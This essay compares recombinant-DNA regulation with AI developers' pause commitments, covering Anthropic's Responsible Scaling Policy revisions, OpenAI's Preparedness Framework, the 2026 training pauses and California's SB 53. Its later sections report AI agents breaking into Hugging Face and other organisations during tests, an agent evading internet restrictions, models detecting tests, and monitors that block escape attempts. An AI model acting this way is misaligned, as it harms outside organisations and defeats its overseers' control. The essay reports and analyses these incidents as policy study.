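Most of the research used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since 1922. British researchers gave it to human volunteers, and it disappeared from their intestines within days. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA into K-12 would not make it capable of causing an epidemic. To cause one, a germ has to survive in the body, attach to the gut, resist the immune system and spread, and K-12 had lost several of these abilities.

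Basic research also provided reassurance. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal genes contain stretches that cells must cut out before they can use the gene. Bacteria generally cannot do this, so they were less likely than previously thought to make a working animal protein by accident.

The NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the original fear more directly. They inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and fed the living bacteria to mice. Mice are very sensitive to polyoma, so even a low rate of infection should have shown up, but they found none. Some preparations with two joined copies of the viral DNA could infect mice when injected, though far less easily than the virus itself. Critics replied that this was still a new route of infection, and that testing one virus could not settle the question for every kind of DNA.

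Rowe and Martin had to do this work in a maximum-security laboratory, which made it slower and more expensive to test whether such precautions were necessary. Their papers appeared in March 1979, a few months after NIH first relaxed the guidelines. In making that first change, NIH relied more on specialists' judgement and existing knowledge about K-12 than on the experiment designed to test the danger.

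#### The bills that failed and the guidelines that changed

The guidelines did not cover companies that worked without federal money. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the research, and several would have applied to everyone doing it. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the field. He withdrew his support in September 1977, citing new evidence, including work by Stanley Cohen of Stanford University that suggested bacteria could combine DNA from different species on their own. But scientists and universities had also lobbied hard against the bills, so the evidence was probably not the only reason none passed.

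Whether a statute would have frozen the 1976 rules in place depends on what it said. If it had created a commission with the power to set its own standards, the commission could have relaxed the rules as NIH did. But once the commission had staff and supporters, Congress would have found it harder to close.

NIH made its first major revision to the guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them. It lowered many security requirements and exempted some experiments entirely. From then on, NIH also had to publish major proposed changes, invite public comment and determine that each change posed no significant risk to health or the environment. In 1980 it allowed most K-12 experiments under ordinary laboratory conditions. By 1982 it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments, but it turned down a proposal to make the guidelines entirely voluntary. In the 1980s it also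 extended its oversight to experiments that put genes into human patients.

### The European route

The European Community, the EU's predecessor, chose legislation, adopting two directives in April 1990. One covered genetically modified microorganisms in laboratories and factories, and the other covered the release of modified organisms, including crops, into the environment. The laboratory directive is the fairer comparison with the NIH guidelines. The EU revised it in 1998, eight and a half years after its adoption, to match the precautions more closely to the risk.

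The rules on crops took much longer to loosen. The EU replaced the release directive with a stricter one in 2001, and for several years around that time it approved no new modified crops. Both directives covered organisms with genetic material altered in ways that do not occur naturally, but exempted those made by older methods that use chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer gene-editing methods did not qualify for this exemption, partly because they lacked a long safety record. After the ruling, a plant with one small, deliberate edit needed a full risk assessment, even though plants with many random mutations from the older methods did not need one.

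The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and Parliament approved the final text on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *European Parliament adopts deregulation rules and rejects seed patent amendments*. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026. According to the European Commission, it will apply from 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants stay under the old rules until then. That is 38 years after the first directive, but only 16 years after scientists described CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, in 2012.

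The new law divides gene-edited plants into two categories, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of genetic changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once regulators have verified that a plant meets this standard, the law treats it much like a conventional plant. Other gene-edited plants fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, notes that the reform does not cover gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

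Evidence about risk supports at least part of this change. The European Food Safety Authority considers category 1 plants no riskier than ordinary plants, according to iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou*, a Czech news report. But the law also had economic aims. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), an official summary, lists innovation and a competitive farming sector alongside protecting health and the environment.

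The line between the categories is also disputed. Eight companies and four farming associations have asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation, according to taz's *Agrarverbände klagen gegen Gentechnikverordnung der EU*. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, argues that the number of changed DNA building blocks is a poor guide to risk because a small change can have a large effect on a plant. Critics of compute thresholds make much the same argument. Slovakia has brought a separate case before the Court of Justice, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, so the courts could still annul the regulation before it applies.

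### How far the comparison with AI holds

The contrast between flexible American guidelines and slow European law is less clear than it appears from the dates. A university that broke the NIH guidelines could lose its federal funding, so they were not purely voluntary. NIH cut off grants to Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. An AI company's safety framework usually has no funder that can enforce it this way. The NIH guidelines are therefore better evidence for rules that an outside body can both revise and enforce than for letting companies revise their own promises.

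NIH was not fully independent either. Its job was to promote the research it regulated, so it had a motive to find the experiments safe. Outsiders could still check much of its reasoning, because researchers published their results and NIH discussed proposed changes in public.

European law was slower partly because people disagreed about more than safety. Critics of modified crops in the 1990s worried about allergies and other health effects, but also about companies gaining control over farmers, as Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) recounts. Evidence that a crop is safe to eat does not resolve the worry about corporate control. The Asilomar organisers had avoided this problem by limiting the meeting mostly to laboratory safety and leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. That made agreement and later revision easier, but left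 important questions for others. An AI commitment that covers catastrophic misuse, job losses and the power of large companies would be similarly hard to revise on evidence about misuse alone.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. K-12 was much the same bacterium in 1982 as in 1976, so each experiment added to what biologists knew about it. A reassuring study of one AI model may not apply to its replacement a few months later. Unlike bacteria, some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

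Commercial pressure was also weaker, at least at first. Most of the scientists who paused in 1974 worked at universities, and they gave up months of research and perhaps the credit for a discovery. Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, started only in 1976. By the time of the main relaxations, investors were taking an interest, so both commercial pressure and the reassuring evidence favored looser rules. AI developers already have billions of dollars in revenue at stake when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

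The feared epidemic also never came. NIH's procedure worked well when the evidence pointed to lower risk and most of the people it regulated wanted looser rules. If Rowe and Martin's mice had developed tumours, NIH would have had to tighten the rules against the wishes of the researchers it funded, and nobody knows whether it would have done so as quickly.

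## Voluntary pause triggers and how they have been revised

An AI company that promises to pause decides for itself whether a model has reached the trigger, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether to keep the promise at all. Nobody has the kind of power over it that NIH had over universities, whose grants NIH could cut off for breaking its guidelines. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training anyway, mostly in response to incidents or on their own judgement.

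### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with tighter security and stricter limits on use at each higher level. The policy included a promise in case models improved faster than the safeguards, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Scaling here means training larger and more capable models. The company also promised to define the conditions for stopping at the next level before it reached the current one, so that there would always be a stated stopping point ahead.

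The main promise stayed firm for more than two years. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But the company was loosening related terms. In March 2025, it stopped promising to define the tests for the next level in advance, because it had found that dangerous capabilities don't appear in clear groups.

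Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied that same month. The earlier text had excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the weapons scenario requires many people to get unrestricted access to a model. It considered a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, more likely to give them that access than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This reasoning about risk is plausible, but Anthropic arrived at it just as it had to meet the standard.

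By early 2026 Anthropic was also struggling to show that its models fell short of a threshold for automated research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write a detailed case for how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, about AI doubling the pace of AI progress.

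Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had revised the text four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. In the July version, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

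### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of its thresholds concerns models that can replace the scarce experts who design new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that all developers protect models at this threshold against theft by most state-backed hackers, which is roughly the fourth of five security levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to share what it learns with policymakers.

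In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do so too, or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic weakened its promise about future models but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

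Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the promise. The report covers the models Anthropic sells and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. It must state how much risk remains after safeguards, whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If the main justification is that other developers are already imposing a similar risk, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which must also describe the company's efforts to warn the public.

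A report needs outside review only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the Trust can also demand a review. Employees provide a further check, but it became slightly weaker in July, when Anthropic decided to give the unredacted report to at least 200 of them instead of to all staff with regular clearance, citing the need to protect sensitive information as the company grows.

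The Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's list of public goals, has produced at least one clear result. Anthropic wanted an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough for readers to see what would count as success, although Anthropic both chose it and judged whether it had been met. A newer goal is to write a policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

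Two duties to delay survive in an appendix on competitors. Both concern models that have crossed the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
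- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Neither duty applies if even one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic. A race is most dangerous in that situation, which the company considers likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic has therefore promised to delay only when delay would barely weaken its position against rivals.

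### Karnofsky's argument for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies, and he later wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and was pushing for the new approach within weeks. As an employee he has an interest in the company's success, but he is also criticising a design he helped create.

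Karnofsky begins with how little anyone knows when they write a commitment. If a company correctly predicts what will be dangerous and which safeguards will help, the commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later, but a bad prediction makes it harder to do the right thing. He thinks the ASL-3 security standard had mixed effects for this reason. It led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its model weights, partly by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that this took effort away from ordinary security work that would have guarded against more kinds of attack.

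Severe consequences can also distort the assessment of risk. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had reached one of the highest thresholds, it would have needed security against state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought such models might well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that level of security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Such a declaration could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he reports enormous pressure to conclude that its models fell short of the thresholds or that its safeguards were on track.

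His remaining point concerns what he calls the grey zone, the period between when a developer can no longer show that the risk from its models is low and when, perhaps much later, it can show others that the risk is high. The old policy called for a pause at the start of this period, when the company would have had little evidence to persuade governments or rivals. Karnofsky expects they would have dismissed the pause as a false alarm, and that rivals would have found it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He accepts that pausing unilaterally could be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to make a binding rule.

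He concludes that companies should set public goals that are ambitious but achievable. Missing them would annoy managers and embarrass the company, and he thinks most of the old policy's influence came from this kind of pressure anyway.

His argument about distortion is the most convincing of these. A company that tests its own product, and must shut down if it fails, has a reason to design a lenient test. But the distortion arises because the company judges its own models, so an independent assessor would reduce it without requiring the company to give up its commitment to pause. Karnofsky replies that no organisation has much experience of such reviews, and that a bad reviewer could do a lot of harm. This is a reason to introduce the reviews gradually, as Anthropic says it is doing.

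### The biology safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are a good test of the grey zone argument because the company adopted them while in that zone. In May 2025 it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would not help people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not shown that the model would. It switched the protections on because, under the rule it had adopted in 2024, this doubt was enough.

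Karnofsky believes that the policy made Anthropic's models harder to misuse on these topics. Because the company needed better classifiers to comply, researchers prioritized them. Teams with other priorities then had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

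The most direct evidence on the danger came from a randomised trial published in 2026, in which researchers gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. If the groups were about the same size, those percentages represent roughly four people and five people.

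The trial was too small to rule out a large effect, although the result looks reassuring. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the models might still have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial also does not show what newer models do. Its participants were novices, so the result does not carry over to trained scientists, the group of concern in the threshold for new kinds of weapon. The participants also did not have to obtain dangerous materials, avoid detection or release a weapon.

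If the trial had found that AI helped a great deal, the finding would probably apply to later models too, since they are generally more capable. A finding of little or no help applies only to the models tested. It is therefore easier for such studies to establish a danger than to rule one out, and developers may remain unsure for a long time whether their models are dangerous.

Anthropic kept its protections in place throughout. They affected only a narrow set of topics and little of its business, so the company could act on the mere possibility of risk. Uncertainty became a reason to drop a duty only at higher thresholds, where the company didn't know how to build the safeguards. This suggests that how burdensome and feasible the safeguards were mattered more than the uncertainty.

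### The critics' case

Many critics accept much of Karnofsky's reasoning. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects to the company having presented it as a commitment. In his view, a developer has not committed to pausing under certain conditions if it can change those conditions whenever it likes. In the end, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

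Habryka thought Anthropic had broken an earlier understanding that it would not push forward the state of the art in AI. When he asked employees about this, he says, they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

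Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that Anthropic would never move them. But he had also thought there was a substantial chance the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on that question, and by April 2026 it stood at about zero.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, lists several ways people may have relied on the promise. Anthropic's staff used it to answer critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. Supporters used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, accepts that the original text and many employees' statements made the promise sound much firmer than it was. He calls that poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He also says staff could follow early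 discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Outsiders therefore went on relying on the promise for another 13 months while people inside the company discussed its replacement.

Karnofsky has answered that he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made an important decision because of it. That challenge is reasonable, since much of the evidence is people's recollections of private conversations. Still, an employee's admission against his company's interest deserves some weight, and the written text supports the critics.

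In thezvi's view, public anger was the only thing that could enforce the promise, so Anthropic cannot dismiss that anger as a misunderstanding. He credits the company for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he now reads its other promises differently, and in a follow-up post he describes version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Habryka has objected to employees still using the word "committed".

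Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. Risk Reports can describe each small increase accurately without ever prompting a pause.

### The dispute over METR's escape clause

Karnofsky says he never expected one company to stop while the others continued. He cites METR's 2023 post introducing these policies, which suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

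Anthropic's own clause was at first much narrower. As Williams and Freund show, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The company widened the clause in October 2024. The new version, in a footnote, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, the company would acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and make the case for regulation to the US government.

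Habryka replies that the employees he spoke to told him Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, but never that the policy depended on what other companies did. The documents partly support both men. Karnofsky had written about escape clauses from the start, but Anthropic's 2023 policy had an exception for emergencies, not for ordinary competition.

Whichever version one takes, Anthropic did not use the clause. It ended the duty when, according to its policy, the dangerous kind of race had not yet arisen, so it never had to tell anyone that its work was unsafe. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the clause. He decided against it because employees would have had two incompatible plans to follow, and because a last-minute change would have looked worse. He also doubts that the admission would have alarmed anybody. METR's wording was based on the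 assumption that the danger would become obvious at a particular point, which he no longer believes. He may be right about the public reaction, but the admission was the part of the clause that would deter a company from using it, and Anthropic avoided having to make it.

### Which beliefs had changed

There was little new evidence that the danger had decreased. Anthropic's models were more capable than in 2023, and the company had found it harder to argue that the risk was low. Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly about correcting design flaws. The company had learned that its tests could not settle whether the risk was low, which is evidence about the trigger rather than the danger.

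Anthropic's view of what was feasible had changed more. By 2026 it had learned how much work even the ASL-3 protections took, and RAND had concluded that its highest security level was not currently possible and would probably need government help. In 2023, when the deadline was much further off, Karnofsky had already doubted that any company could quickly secure its models against state-backed hackers, but he hoped that the industry would have more time or that regulation would arrive.

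Anthropic's policy emphasizes rivals' conduct most as the reason for revising its pause commitment, but Karnofsky says the lack of regulation was already well known by February. Eleven other companies had followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, though not all of them copied the pause. In June 2026 the company repeated its argument that one developer pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

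Anthropic changed its policy because it no longer believed that a pause by one company would make the world safer, and because the safeguards required to avoid a pause had turned out to be too expensive or impossible. The policy's premise about risk had not failed. If rivals, politics and costs had stayed as they were in 2023, inconclusive tests alone would have justified improving the thresholds but not ending the duty to delay.

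Williams and Freund still think dropping the promise was better than the alternatives. If the company had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to understate how much risk it was adding. They first reacted negatively to the policy but became more positive after studying it closely, particularly because they value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. They worried less than others did about losing the promise, partly because they already thought a real pause was unlikely. If they were right about that, the promise had been worth less since 2023 than many people believed, and the world lost little when the company dropped it in February 2026.

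The choice stopped being hypothetical within nine months, when Anthropic declared in its November 2026 prospectus that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. Williams and Freund trace that threshold to one of the highest thresholds in the old policy. Under the old duties, the same finding would have required the company to have much stronger security, use its escape clause or pause.

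The declaration also supports Karnofsky's claim about distortion, since Anthropic made it only after removing the penalty. But this is a single case, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Prospective investors had a legal right to know important facts, which may explain the company's frankness just as well.

### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. This is a pause trigger, and OpenAI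 can meet the condition for lifting the pause by itself.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Unlike Anthropic's revision, this provision requires confirmation that a rival has already released such a system.

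The first real test of the Critical rule came on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra" (August 2026). On September 1 it classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, as it describes in "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Two days later it began giving selected customers access. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" (September 2026).

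The 2025 text allows OpenAI to release a model two days after rating it Critical if it has specified adequate safeguards by then. The trigger did have some effect, since the possibility of a Critical rating led the company to restrict work on the model during development, and the rating itself came with tighter limits on use. But OpenAI rated the model, set the standard for the safeguards and decided that it had met that standard, all within a few weeks. It was also preparing to rewrite its safety rules at the time, according to Axios' "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). An outsider cannot tell from this sequence alone whether OpenAI designed the safeguards to match the danger or set the standard to match the safeguards it had.

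### The training pauses of 2026

The other pauses of 2026 mostly followed events that no threshold described. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report," August 2026). On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until August 28.

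Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). The company halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", August 2026).

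On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026). The Associated Press's "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites" (September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters's "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026).

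No such incident prompted Anthropic's delay of November 30. Amodei wanted time to secure the new model's weights and make its behaviour more reliable, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. News reports disagreed about what it had paused. Nolan describes a delay of at least six weeks in training, whereas *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models. A delay in training would also delay release, but a company that paused only release could keep building more powerful models and using them internally.

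| When | Company | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2026** | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls | Possible Critical rating |
| **August 2026** | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Attack on Hugging Face |
| **Summer 2026** | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Break-ins during tests |
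| **September 2026** | OpenAI | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Agents evading or exceeding their limits |
| **November 2026** | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | The company's own judgement |

Only the restriction on Astra clearly followed from a published threshold. In the other cases the companies made new judgements, most of them after something had gone wrong. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be willing to stop without a promise that forces it to. It also shows a limit of fixed triggers, because the thresholds of 2023 to 2025 mostly described models' capabilities, while the incidents of 2026 concerned their behaviour when safeguards or test environments failed.

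But these pauses do not refute the critics. One critic, thezvi, had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Six weeks is not very long, and the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The share price doesn't measure the full cost of a delay, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors saw a large sacrifice.

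Both companies have also introduced fixed triggers on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These triggers avoid most of Karnofsky's objections. They respond to behaviour the company can observe, and a false alarm interrupts one task instead of setting development back by months. The companies are therefore more likely to leave them switched on.

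Amodei has proposed a similar rule for whole models, a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, according to Nolan. A waiting period doesn't depend on finding that a model is dangerous, so there are fewer judgments to distort, although someone still has to decide which models count as significantly more powerful. Two weeks may also be too short to discover a serious problem.

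The companies' larger pauses were vaguer about how they would end. OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and Anthropic may extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued in June that a meaningful pause needs agreed conditions for starting and lifting it, and someone to oversee it. But Anthropic alone decided when to start its own delay in November and will alone decide when to end it.

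## When the law makes a company keep its own framework

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has legally required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law leaves each company to choose its own thresholds and safeguards, including what would make it pause. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement the law, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

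### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards for models that might reach them, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The law requires the company to describe its approach to each subject but does not set how strict that approach must be. A promise to consult outside experts "where appropriate" would probably meet the requirement on outside assessment, and so would a promise of an independent audit before every release.

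Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material modification, a company has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. The law defines neither a "material modification" nor an adequate justification. The 30 days appear to run from the change itself, so a company could work under looser rules for a month before the public learned of them.

Another of the ten subjects is how the company will update the framework, so the company must also follow its own revision rule. If its framework requires a board vote before any change, skipping the vote would apparently break the law.

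The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company that must publish a framework. One bad decision might count as several violations, but the statute has no rule for counting them.

The state also has to find out about a breach. Companies send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. But the advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's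 suspicions.

An earlier version of the bill required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from their frameworks if they explain why. State officials have no authority to review the redacted material, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

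### New York, Illinois and the EU

SB 53 inspired New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to *Trust but Verify*. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that New York would add a specialised office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. She also announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

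In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its rules on revision, as Zhu (2026) describes them in *Silent Revision*, are tighter than California's:

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Review** | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| **Who receives a changed framework** | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days |
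| **Explanation** | A justification | A changelog saying how and why the framework changed |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California law doesn't require any official to approve a framework, and no official can reject one for being weaker than the last. The Attorney General can sue a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a company that deleted its thresholds would risk being sued, though one that doubled them and gave a reason probably wouldn't.

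The AI Office does not approve frameworks in advance either, but it is in a better position to object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Code sets criteria for what a framework must contain, which gives the Office a standard for judging a revised version. The Commission, which the Office is part of, can also evaluate a model directly. If it finds serious grounds for concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards or take the model off the market. The Commission has this power regardless of what the developer's framework promises, even if the developer weakens that framework.

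### Alleged breaches

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes this as a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

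The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the law. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) explains that the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place before release.

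OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had clarified in the safety report that it meant to require the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

This reading may well be what OpenAI originally meant. But it published the explanation alongside the model that had triggered the rule, in a report on that model rather than in a new version of the framework. The explanation was arguably a material modification that needed a justification if it narrowed the duty, but not if it only stated what the duty had always been. SB 53 does not specify whether an ambiguous framework should be read in the company's favor. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a framework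 is not a contract.

The case also shows how enforcement could discourage caution. OpenAI gave the model the higher rating without proof that it was necessary, and the rating exposed the company to a legal complaint. Another developer in the same position might wait for proof before giving a model the higher rating.

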